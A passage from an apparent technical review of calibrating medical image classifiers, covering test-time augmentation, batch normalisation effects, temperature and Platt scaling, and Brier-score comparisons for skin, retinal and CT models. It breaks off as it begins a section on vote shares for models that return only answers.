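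A lower base rate of melanoma may explain some of this, since half of the training images showed melanomas but only 26% of the New York images did. Calling every lesion a mole would have been right 74.0% of the time in New York, slightly more often than the augmented classifier at the lowest threshold, but would have missed every melanoma. If melanomas and moles each look the same at both sites, Bayes' rule lowers the log odds of melanoma by $\log(614/216) \approx 1.04$ to account for the difference, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.26. Flips and rotations cannot make this adjustment. The referral results also don't separate missed melanomas from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a patient.

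Other referral studies suggest that the weak point is the ranking of cases by uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained deep ensembles on skin images pooled from 18 sources. Referring the most uncertain 20% of cases cut the error on the rest from 7.4% to 2.5%, but the test images came from the same sources as the training images. The models were also confident about the lesions that nearly all of them got wrong, so an uncertainty threshold would not refer those lesions. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) describes a worse failure with photographs of the retina. Referring 73 of 366 patients from the training dataset left no missed disease among the others. On a different dataset, the same model again kept about 80% of cases but missed 519 patients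 with disease. Averaging over views can improve a ranking, but the gains in New York were too small to correct one this poor.

Confidence thresholds are no safer with general-purpose models. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models that accept images and text, and asked each for its confidence. All three were overconfident and gave almost the same confidence on cases dermatologists found easy as on those they found hard.

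### Calibrating before or after averaging

Earlier experiments favoured fitting the temperature after averaging, but they mostly tested on data like the validation set. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared both orders under realistic shifts. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and combined networks into ensembles of three. The shifted test sets included mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital and tissue slides with different staining. Calibrating each network before averaging gave lower ECE on the shifted images, while calibrating after averaging was better on ordinary test images for five of the eight tasks.

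The likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks produces underconfidence, which partly cancels the overconfidence caused by shift. This also fits the 2023 results, where a calibrator fitted to single predictions gave a slightly higher ECE on skin images from the training hospitals and a lower one on corrupted CIFAR images. Neither group compared the two orders of calibrating and averaging for views of one image. The cancellation depends on the size of the shift, which a hospital rarely knows in advance.

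Roschewitz and colleagues found that, with every calibrator they tried, ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks. Fine-tuned foundation models (large models pretrained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted images. Based on a further experiment, the researchers attributed this to pretraining rather than model size. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each with its own temperature.

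Some methods for calibrating a single network need only one model run per prediction. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures to the validation set, about a tenth as many as the real images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. Fitting a temperature to this mixture improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on ordinary images, and it usually harmed ensembles. May and colleagues altered the training images instead. One such method cut the ECE of a small melanoma classifier from 5.0% to 1.8% with almost no change in its ability to rank cases, but they tested only on images from the same collection as the training images. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner did not compare their five-run method with Tomani's, which alters the validation images, so it is unclear whether five runs calibrate better under shift than one run with a more robust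 calibrator. The extra runs did raise accuracy.

Their nine networks are older designs, and newer ones can become better calibrated under shift on ImageNet. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned newer networks on photographs of seven types of skin lesion, applied 15 kinds of corruption, and found that the ECE rose with the error for every network. This included ConvNeXt, which had stayed underconfident on ImageNet even under severe shift. Averaging lowers confidence, so it may still help a modern skin classifier at a new hospital.

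## Small medical images on which augmentation did harm

The skin cancer networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and averaging over views made them more accurate. Networks trained from scratch on much smaller images can lose accuracy instead. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, a preprint from April 2026, Medeiros measured losses of up to 31.6 percentage points from ordinary flips, rotations, crops and brightness changes.

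### Twelve comparisons

The images came from *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), a public collection of published medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels for comparing learning algorithms. Medeiros used three of its sets: colorectal tissue in nine classes, skin lesions in seven and blood cells in eight. For each set, Medeiros trained four models on unaltered images: a logistic regression on the raw pixels, a two-layer network without convolutions, a small convolutional network with about 95,000 weights, and ResNet-18 with about 11 million.

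The number of views at test time ranged from 1 to 100. The alterations were geometric (flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees and crops to at least 80% of the image), intensity-based (brightness, contrast and blur), or a mix of both. The main experiments left the clean input out of the average. The table gives percent accuracy for the clean input and for probabilities averaged over 50 mixed views.

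| Model | Tissue, clean | Tissue, 50 views | Skin, clean | Skin, 50 views | Blood, clean | Blood, 50 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3 | 46.0 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 67.1 |
| Two-layer network | 50.4 | 49.9 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 73.2 | 94.5 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 55.4 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 95.7 | 85.7 |

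Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 pairs, but three of those losses are smaller than one point. On skin images, the two-layer network classified about two fewer of the 2,005 test images correctly, and ResNet-18 classified about 32 more correctly. About two thirds of the skin images show ordinary moles, so the logistic regression was barely better than always answering "mole" and had little accuracy to lose. The large losses were on tissue and blood, where the convolutional networks had been accurate. Their accuracy on unaltered images was normal for this collection, since Yang and colleagues had obtained 90.7% on tissue, 73.5% on skin and 95.8% on blood with ResNet-18.

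Majority voting and confidence-weighted averaging gave about the same accuracy as plain averaging, so the problem was in the predictions on the views rather than the rule for combining them.

### Calibration in both directions

ResNet-18 was badly calibrated on skin images, and averaging cut its ECE from 0.196 to 0.039. The small convolutional network was already very well calibrated on blood cells, and averaging raised its ECE from 0.011 to 0.136. Medeiros concludes that augmentation may help when a model is poorly calibrated and the alterations suit the task, though only one of the twelve pairs supports this.

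Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE. ResNet-18 was probably overconfident on the skin images, since it had 11 million weights and only 7,007 training images. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on clean inputs was about 0.94. Averaging over 50 views gave an accuracy of 0.758 and a mean confidence of at most 0.80. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would have narrowed mostly because confidence fell.

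The blood cell result is harder to interpret because the paper reports only accuracy and ECE. ECE does not show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident, and these need opposite corrections. With an accuracy of 0.798 and an ECE of 0.136, mean confidence could lie between 0.66 and 0.93. Near 0.93, the network would be overconfident, having stayed almost as confident as it was on clean images while making many more mistakes. Near 0.66, it would be underconfident, because the views disagreed so much that confidence fell further than accuracy.

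### Stored statistics and shared errors

Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to batch normalisation, a component of both convolutional networks. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs in the image. Batch normalisation keeps the values in each channel on a standard scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

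Here $x$ is a value in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both. At prediction time it uses the stored averages, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in its batch.

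Batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations stored from the training images. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A value of 12 on the clean image becomes 1. If the alteration lowers every value in the channel by 3, the same spot gives 9, which becomes −0.5. Many networks, including ResNet-18, then replace negative values with zero, so the signal at that spot is lost. Later layers receive the distorted signal, and their stored statistics no longer fit either. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, showed on corrupted photographs that signals inside a network can leave the range they had in training, and that Brier scores get worse as they do.

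Averaging cannot repair an error that all views share. For one image, let $p_0$ be the probability of the true class on the clean input. Let $b$ be the difference between $p_0$ and the mean probability over all possible views, and $s$ the standard deviation from view to view. The average $\bar{p}_N$ of $N$ random views then differs from $p_0$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar{p}_N - p_0)^2\bigr] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}.$$

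With $b = -0.3$ and $s = 0.2$, the result is 0.130 for one view, 0.094 for ten and 0.090 for a hundred. The random part shrinks quickly as views are added, but the shared part, $b^2 = 0.09$, stays the same.

On tissue images, ResNet-18 lost as much as 43 points of accuracy with a single augmented view and 31.6 points with 50. The small convolutional network lost 37.0 points with one view and 28.6 with 50. These results contradict the claim in the preprint's abstract that the harm worsens with more views. They match its section on the number of views, which describes a sharp drop at the first view and then a slow, partial recovery. More computation did give worse results than a single run on the clean input, but a hundred views were generally no worse than one.

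### Testing the explanation

In a follow-up, Medeiros added the clean input to the average. With one view, this cut the small network's loss on tissue from 37.0 to 8.6 points and ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 to 2.6. The benefit faded as views were added, because the clean input makes up half of the average with one view but only an eleventh with ten. At ten views, ResNet-18 lost 7.2 points on blood cells with the clean input and 9.2 without it. In this version, adding views does make the results worse. Giving the clean input a fixed share, as Conde and colleagues did in their blend, would prevent the dilution.

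Recomputing the stored statistics from the altered test images tests the batch normalisation account more directly. In the example above, the altered channel has a mean of 7, so the value of 9 becomes 1 again, as on the clean image. On blood cells this nearly removed the damage, and ResNet-18 lost only 1.3 points at ten views with the clean input included. On tissue, recomputing the statistics made accuracy worse. Medeiros suggests that the altered tissue images were too different from the training images to give reliable estimates. The tissue test images also come from a different clinical centre than the training images, so the stored statistics probably fitted them imperfectly even before alteration. If mismatched statistics were the whole problem, recomputing them should have helped here too.

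Nado and colleagues had also seen mixed results when they replaced the stored statistics with those of the current batch of test images. On artificially corrupted photographs, this improved both accuracy and calibration. On ImageNet-V2 it lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32%, although the ECE improved from 0.085 to 0.065. It also did worse than the stored statistics for a network pretrained on 300 million images. The method needs a batch of about 100 test images. Statistics from one batch worked almost as well for later images with the same kind of corruption, so a user could compute them just once.

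The results for different types of alteration also fit the batch normalisation explanation poorly. With 25 views of each blood cell, ResNet-18 reached 90.1% with intensity changes, 88.1% with geometric changes and 85.4% with both, against 95.7% on the clean input. A flip leaves the mean and variance of the pixels unchanged, while a change of brightness shifts the mean. Mismatched statistics should therefore make intensity changes more harmful, at least in the first layers. Geometric changes may have done more harm because the network had only been trained on patterns at certain angles and sizes.

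Image size probably contributed too. Each pixel of a tissue image stands for an 8 by 8 block of the original, and rotating or rescaling the image blends neighbouring pixels, which can erase a texture only one or two pixels wide. Medeiros expects augmentation to be safer on larger images for a different reason, that alterations change a smaller proportion of the pixels, but a 15-degree rotation moves the same share of the picture at any size.

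The simpler models provide the clearest evidence of another cause. Medeiros lists no batch normalisation in the logistic regression or the two-layer network, yet they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells, almost as much as ResNet-18's 10.0. A logistic regression has a fixed weight for every pixel position, so flipping a cell pairs its pixels with the wrong weights. All four models learned only from unaltered images. Batch normalisation seems to be one way the mismatch between training images and altered test images does damage, and an important one for ResNet-18 on blood cells.

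Training with the alterations that the model will meet at test time is the obvious remedy, and the CIFAR results of Molchanov and colleagues also support it, but it does not remove the mismatch entirely. He, Xie and colleagues (2019) found in *Data Augmentation Revisited* that intensive augmentation opens a considerable gap between clean and altered data, and they gained accuracy by finishing the training on less altered images. Keeping separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and altered training images does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020), a naive separation often made models worse, while weak alterations significantly improved the results.

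### Larger images, pretrained networks

The 2026 preprint therefore tested augmentation under conditions that make failure more likely, with tiny images and models trained from scratch on unaltered images. It also has a single author, and its main table gives one accuracy per pair, with no measure of how much accuracy would vary between training runs. Yang and colleagues warn that their shrunken images are not meant for clinical use. Losses this large are unlikely in hospital systems, but smaller ones do occur there.

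Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 20 views of each retinal photograph at 392 by 392 pixels. They used two vision transformers, one pretrained on a large collection of general photographs and the other, RETFound-Green, on a large collection of retinal ones. They trained only a final classification layer, with crops, flips, rotations, colour changes and blur. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which rescales each input separately and stores no training statistics. The table gives the ECE and the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

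| Network and disease | ECE, one run | ECE, 20 views | AUROC, one run | AUROC, 20 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, macular degeneration | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.911 | 0.903 |
| General, diabetic retinopathy | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
| General, glaucoma | 0.171 | 0.059 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| RETFound-Green, macular degeneration | 0.276 | 0.173 | 0.883 | 0.810 |
| RETFound-Green, diabetic retinopathy | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.819 | 0.766 |
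| RETFound-Green, glaucoma | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.913 | 0.905 |

The ECE fell where it had been high and rose slightly where it had been low, much as it did on the small images. But a high initial ECE does not guarantee that augmentation will help. When Jebeli and colleagues trained the general network's final layer with a loss function designed to improve calibration, augmentation raised its ECE for diabetic retinopathy from 0.165 to 0.173.

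For macular degeneration, test-time augmentation made RETFound-Green better calibrated but much worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. Its Brier score still improved, from 0.172 to 0.118, so even a proper score did not reveal the worse discrimination. A post-hoc calibrator that preserves the order of the scores could have lowered the ECE with one model run per image and without changing the AUROC.

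Test-time augmentation also helped or hurt other medical classifiers depending on the network. In *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* (2026), 16 views raised an ensemble's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.009, but lowered one vision transformer's by 0.004. On dental X-rays, *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification* (2025) found that five views raised one network's accuracy from 81.2% to 84.9% but lowered a closely related network's from 61.9% to 57.5%.

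### Letting validation data decide

When the effect is this hard to predict, a user can use labelled data to decide whether to augment. Ocak and Çatak (2026), in *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, did so for a network that classifies bone X-rays as normal, benign or malignant. They had 3,746 images, scaled to 384 by 384 pixels, and fine-tuned a pretrained network with flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees. At test time they used four views: the clean input, a horizontal flip and rotations of 5 degrees in either direction. The network had therefore been trained on every kind of alteration used at test time.

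Ocak and Çatak split the data into five folds and tested on each in turn. In each round they held out about 428 validation images and used them to compare a single run on the clean input with the average of the four views. They then made the test predictions with whichever method had the higher balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the three classes. The average was better in three folds and the single run in two. Balanced accuracy on the test images differed by only 0.09 to 1.07 points between the two methods in a version of the network without patient data such as age and sex, for which they tested both methods in every fold.

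The validation sets are too small to measure these differences reliably. About 9% of the images show malignant tumours, or roughly 39 in each validation set, so classifying one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by about 0.85 points. A single image could therefore decide between two methods that are within a point of each other, although validation would easily have caught a loss of 30 points like those on the small tissue images. When the methods are this close, the single run is the better default because it takes a quarter of the computation.

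The selection ignored calibration, which turned out to be poor. Over all five folds, accuracy was 96.05% and the ECE was 0.265. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so with 4% of answers wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of the ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, and mean confidence was therefore at most about 0.78. In the first fold, fitting a temperature of 0.313, which sharpens the probabilities strongly, cut the ECE from 0.267 to 0.018. Ocak and Çatak blame the high ECE partly on class imbalance, but a single temperature would not have corrected an error caused by imbalance.

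The four views probably contributed little to this underconfidence. Ocak and Çatak trained the network with mixup, label smoothing and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well), and all three lower confidence. They did not report the ECE separately for one run and for four views. But in the third fold, for which validation had chosen the single run, the correctly classified lesions they show as examples had confidences of only 62% to 75%.

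## CT scan classifiers of which only the output probabilities are known

A hospital that buys software to read its CT scans usually sees only a score for each scan, because the vendor keeps the network's weights and training data. *Is a score enough?*, a commentary on such tools, notes that these scores often represent the probability of a disease, with little transparency about how the software produces them. Dropout and deep ensembles need the weights or a new round of training, so the hospital cannot use them. It can, however, run the software on altered scans and record the new scores. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) used altered scans to test whether closed models fail on poor-quality images. Le and colleagues used them to calibrate the scores.

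### Stand-ins for commercial software

Le and colleagues fine-tuned Merlin, a large model pretrained on CT scans, and then worked only with its output probabilities. They did not test a commercial system. The two tasks were detecting lung clots (pulmonary embolism) and detecting bleeding inside the skull. For each task, they trained three models with different random seeds and averaged the results.

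The lung clot data had 12,716 training scans, 1,838 validation scans and 3,676 test scans, and 24% of the scans showed clots. The brain data had 15,215 training scans, 2,174 validation scans and 4,354 test scans, and 41% of the scans showed bleeding.

The views came from six types of alteration. Scaling, rotation and shearing (slanting the image) changed the geometry, while motion blur, noise and undersampling (taking fewer measurements per scan) imitated problems during the scan. Each type came in three strengths, which a radiologist reviewed for plausibility. Medium undersampling, for example, corresponds to about half the radiation dose. Including the clean input, each prediction took 19 model runs.

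### DualTTA

DualTTA joins two methods from the earlier experiments on photographs, a separate weight for each view and V-ATTA's blend with the clean prediction. If $p_m(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for view $m$ and $\theta_m \ge 0$ its weight, the aggregate over the 18 views is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{18} \theta_m\, p_m(x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{18} \theta_m},$$

and the output gives it a share $\omega(x)$ and the clean prediction $p_0(x)$ the rest. The share depends on the scan. Let $\omega^*$ be its learned upper limit and $\omega_{\text{keep}}(x)$ the largest share up to $\omega^*$ that leaves the predicted class unchanged. With $\hat{s}$ for the confidence of the aggregate and $s_0$ for that of the clean prediction,

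$$\omega(x) = \omega^* \ \text{ if } \hat{s} > s_0 + 0.10, \qquad \omega(x) = \omega_{\text{keep}}(x) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The predicted class can change only if the aggregate's confidence exceeds that of the clean prediction by more than ten percentage points. Le and colleagues fitted the 18 weights and the limit by minimising the negative log-likelihood on the validation scans. They always kept the predicted class during fitting and allowed it to change only at test time.

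Suppose the clean scan gives a clot probability of 0.55 and the aggregate's share of the output is limited to 0.8. If the aggregate gives a clot probability of 0.25, its confidence in "no clot" is 0.75, which is 0.20 above the clean scan's 0.55. The output is $0.2 \times 0.55 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.31$, and the prediction changes to "no clot". If the aggregate gives 0.40, its confidence in "no clot" is 0.60, only 0.05 above 0.55, so the class must stay the same. The aggregate's share then drops to one third, and the output is 0.50.

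Le and colleagues present the exception as a way to correct overconfident errors, but it cannot correct the most confident ones. Confidence cannot be higher than 1, so no aggregate can exceed a clean prediction of 0.90 or more by over ten points, and a wrong answer at 0.95 always keeps its class.

### The full comparison

The table gives the mean results for the three models. The ECE uses ten bins between 0 and 1 and appears to compare the probability of disease with the share of scans that show it, as the paper's reliability diagrams do.

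| Method | Model runs per scan | Clots, ECE | Clots, Brier | Bleeds, ECE | Bleeds, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input only | 1 | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Test-time dropout | 100 | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 3 | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Plain average | 19 | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
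| Maximum | 19 | 0.336 | 0.293 | 0.229 | 0.180 |
| Greedy search | up to 3 | 0.206 | 0.215 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| V-ATTA | 19 | 0.129 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| One weight per view | 19 | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| DualTTA | 19 | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

DualTTA had the lowest ECE on both tasks. For lung clots, learning one weight per view barely improved on a plain average (ECE 0.159 against 0.161), while the methods that also blend in the clean prediction did better. For brain bleeds, the plain average and the greedy search both had a worse ECE than a single run.

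The maximum rule worsened the probability estimates most. For each class $c$, it takes the largest of the 19 predicted probabilities, $\tilde{p}(x)_c = \max_m p_m(x)_c$. If three versions of a scan give clot probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the rule returns 0.6 for a clot and 0.8 for no clot, which do not sum to one. The maximum is at least as large as the first prediction, so the rule never lowers the probability of disease. Adding views makes an extreme value more likely, which increases the overstatement.

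Le and colleagues also refitted DualTTA with one type of alteration at all three strengths, and with all six types at one strength. For lung clots, every reduced version improved on the clean input, but none matched the full set. For brain bleeds, the reduced versions differed little from each other. The full set has 18 weights and the reduced versions have only three or six, so its advantage on lung clots may come as much from greater freedom in fitting as from the variety of alterations.

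### Comparing the scores with the base rate

DualTTA cut the ECE for lung clots by 54%, but a forecaster who ignores the scans can achieve a lower ECE. Le and colleagues do not make this comparison. The calculations below are approximate because they use their published averages.

The comparison depends on which version of the Brier score Le and colleagues used, and the paper gives no formula. If they counted the errors on both classes, which doubles the score, DualTTA's 0.185 would correspond to 0.093 in the single-event version, which scores only the probability of disease. The AUROC was 0.651 on the clean input and similar with the other methods. If the scores for scans with and without disease follow normal curves of equal width, even a perfectly calibrated model with this AUROC would have a single-event Brier score of about 0.172. The published scores must therefore use the single-event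 version.

In that version, forecasting 24% for every scan gives a Brier score of $0.24 \times 0.76 = 0.182$. All ten methods in the table scored worse on lung clots. DualTTA came closest at 0.185, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.009 between the three models. The constant forecast would also have an ECE close to zero.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this benchmark to test whether a forecast is useful. As in the split used for the skin cancer classifiers, the score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the score of the constant forecast, so a model beats the constant forecast only if its discrimination term exceeds its miscalibration term. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this split step by step.

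A model that fails this test can still be useful. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that when the true risks all lie near the average, even perfect forecasts score about the same as always predicting the base rate. The lung clot models rank scans somewhat better than chance, but their miscalibration hides this small advantage.

The brain bleed models easily beat a constant forecast of the base rate. At a prevalence of 41%, that forecast scores $0.41 \times 0.59 = 0.242$, compared with 0.081 for a single run on the clean input and 0.074 for DualTTA. The models' AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96. Almost all of their advantage over the base rate existed before augmentation and would have existed without any calibration.

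### Where the lung clot gain came from

The lung clot models must have overstated the risk. A model that understated it by 0.239 when 24% of patients have clots would have to give almost everyone a probability near zero. A temperature well above 1 would have raised those probabilities and removed much of the error, but temperature scaling left the ECE unchanged. If the models overstated the risk at every level, their average forecast was about $0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$, twice the true frequency.

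Such an error is easy to remove. If forecasts $p$ exceed the outcomes $y$ by $g$ on average, subtracting $g$ from every forecast gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-g-y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] - g^2.$$

For the clean input this is $0.231 - 0.239^2 = 0.174$, which is better than DualTTA's 0.185 and slightly better than the constant forecast. It is also close to the 0.172 that perfect calibration would give, so the models seem to have overstated the risk by a similar amount throughout. The same subtraction lowers DualTTA's score to about 0.173. With the overstatement removed from both, the 18 extra model runs per scan improve the Brier score by about 0.001.

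The overstatement also explains why dropout and the ensemble did so little. Both methods average several sets of forecasts, so their mean forecast is the average of the means of those sets. If three networks each have a mean forecast near 0.48, their ensemble does too, however much they disagree about individual scans. Disagreement can lower confidence in the predicted class, but it cannot change the average probability of disease.

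For the same reason, the plain average of 19 predictions could reduce the error only if the altered scans received lower clot probabilities than the clean ones. The average's ECE of 0.161 means that its mean forecast was at most 0.40. The alterations shifted the model's output, as they did on small medical images, but here they happened to lower probabilities that were too high. On a model that understated the risk, the same shift would have made calibration worse.

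### Why a temperature did not help

Temperature scaling either pulls all probabilities towards one half or pushes them all away from it, so it cannot correct a model that overstates the probability of one class. Such a model's probabilities for that class are too high on both sides of one half, so those above should move towards one half and those below should move away from it.

In an invented example with the same pattern as the lung clot results, a model gives half of the patients a clot probability of 0.60 and the other half 0.40. Clots are present in 32% of the first group and 16% of the second, for an overall prevalence of 24%.

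| Forecast | Riskier half | Other half | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.244 |
| Best temperature (1.26) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.244 |
| Constant base rate | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Stretch and shift | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.176 |

Temperature scaling lowers one forecast by as much as it raises the other, so their mean stays at 0.50. This mean is 0.26 above the prevalence, so no temperature can bring the ECE below 0.26.

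The last row uses Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's log odds. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) presents it alongside temperature scaling. If $z$ is the log odds of the output probability and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, temperature scaling gives $\sigma(z/T)$ and Platt scaling gives $\sigma(az+b)$. The slope $a$ scales the log odds, as $1/T$ does, and the intercept $b$ shifts them. In the example, $a = 1.12$ and $b = -1.21$ turn a probability of 0.60 into 0.32 and one of 0.40 into 0.16.

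The fitting rule guarantees that the shift removes the general overstatement. At the minimum of the negative log-likelihood, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, which means

$$\sum_i \bigl(\sigma(az_i+b) - y_i\bigr) = 0.$$

The mean forecast therefore equals the frequency of disease on the validation scans. Temperature scaling does not guarantee this equality. Hoessly recommends checking calibration by the difference between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, which a hospital can compute before it chooses a calibrator.

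### Calibrators that need only the outputs

Le and colleagues group temperature scaling with the methods that require access to the model's internals. It does not require this. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class,

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and a constant added to all logits does not change the softmax. Dividing the log-probabilities by $T$ and applying the softmax again therefore gives exactly the same result as dividing the hidden logits. The guide to a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, describes this procedure, with a tiny constant added to avoid the logarithm of zero. Rounding sets a limit in practice. If the software reports two decimals, log odds of 6 and 9 both appear as 1.00, and no calibrator can tell them apart.

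Platt scaling and isotonic regression also work from the output probabilities, according to scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV*. Both can correct a model that overstates one class, but the comparison included neither. Both need labelled scans, as does DualTTA, which learned 19 numbers from about 2,000 scans, while Platt scaling learns only two. scikit-learn advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 cases, but both validation sets had more than 1,000. Either method would need one model run per scan.

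Three medical studies suggest what the missing comparators might have done:

- Hwang, Kim and colleagues, in *Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning*, found that their model overstated the likelihood of abnormalities. A simple recalibration of its output scores improved calibration without harming discrimination.
- *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics* started from nearly the same position as the lung clot models, with an ECE of 0.275 and a Brier score of 0.229. Platt scaling lowered these to 0.084 and 0.132 and left the AUROC at 0.887. The test set was small, and the 95% interval for the new ECE ran from 0.046 to 0.218.
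- *A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis* compared all three calibrators on a detector for a parasitic skin disease. Temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.120 to 0.156, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.046 and isotonic regression to 0.023.

In the leishmaniasis study, Platt scaling also made the detector call every slide infected. About 94% of the slides were infected, and the scaling moved every probability above one half. Specificity fell from 100% to zero, although the ranking of the slides did not change. For lung clots, the shift would go the other way. At a prevalence of 24%, a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.65 would give only one or two scans in a hundred a probability above one half, so it would miss nearly every clot at that threshold.

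When the probabilities change, the user has to change the decision threshold too. If a missed clot is nine times as harmful as a needless check, the expected harm of ignoring a scan with clot probability $p$ is $9p$ and that of checking it is $1-p$, so the radiologist should check every scan with a probability above 0.10. This calculation works only with calibrated probabilities. It also makes DualTTA's elaborate protection of the predicted class less important, because a class set by an arbitrary threshold of one half has little clinical meaning when the disease is uncommon.

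### Commercial models and other hospitals

The lung clot models do not represent software in use well. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (DePry, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) combined six studies of two cleared products, covering 9,102 scans. The products found 93% of clots and correctly marked 98% of the scans without one as negative, though results varied considerably between studies. At the same 98% specificity, a model with an AUROC of 0.65 would find roughly 7% of clots, if its scores follow the normal curves assumed above.

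Even for a research model, the ranking was weak. The scans came from *INSPECT* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2023), a public collection assembled at Stanford, whose own baseline for CT images reached an AUROC of 0.721. Some of the difficulty comes from the data. A language model assigned the labels from radiologists' reports, so some may be wrong, and the labels include clots in the smallest branches of the arteries.

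The brain bleed models are closer to a usable product, and on them DualTTA had no clear advantage. Its ECE was 0.029, against 0.030 for V-ATTA, 0.031 for the ensemble and 0.032 for temperature scaling. The standard deviations between training runs were 0.005 to 0.013, larger than any of these differences. The ensemble had the best Brier score, 0.069 against 0.074. A hospital cannot build an ensemble from software it does not control, but it can use temperature scaling, which gave almost the same calibration as DualTTA while running the model once instead of 19 times.

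Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. The leishmaniasis detector had an AUROC of 0.983 but an ECE of 0.120, so a commercial product may still need its outputs shifted as well as rescaled.

Differences in prevalence between hospitals make such a shift more likely. Huang and colleagues report clots in 18.0% of the scans in their official test set, compared with 24% in the selection that Le and colleagues used. The Bayes' rule correction described for the New York melanomas would lower the log odds of a clot by 0.36 in the group with the lower prevalence, changing a probability of 0.50 to 0.41 and one of 0.24 to 0.18.

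*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. Networks were calibrated on validation images, and the class frequencies in the test images were then changed, up to a ratio of ten to one. Temperature scaling did not keep the networks calibrated under these shifts. Adding one intercept per class and reweighting the validation images to match the expected frequencies kept the calibration error close to zero. The method needs no labelled images from the new hospital, only an estimate of how common each disease is there, and it still worked when that estimate was somewhat wrong.

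Le and colleagues tested each model only on scans from the same source as its validation set, and leave tests across scanners and institutions to future work. If the altered scans do lower the predicted probabilities of lung clots by a roughly fixed amount, that amount is right only for one prevalence and one scanner, and a hospital with different patients would have to refit the weights.

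## Models that return only an answer: rotated images and reworded questions

The CT scan models returned a probability, but many commercial services don't. An image classifier may return only a label, and a chatbot only a sentence. The user then has no probability to average or to rescale with a temperature, but can still alter the input, send it again and count how often the answer stays the same.

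### Turning votes into a number

Let $A$ be the service's answer to the clean input, or the most frequent answer, and let $f(T_i(x))$ be its answer to the $i$-th of $N$ views. The vote share is the fraction of views that give the same answer:

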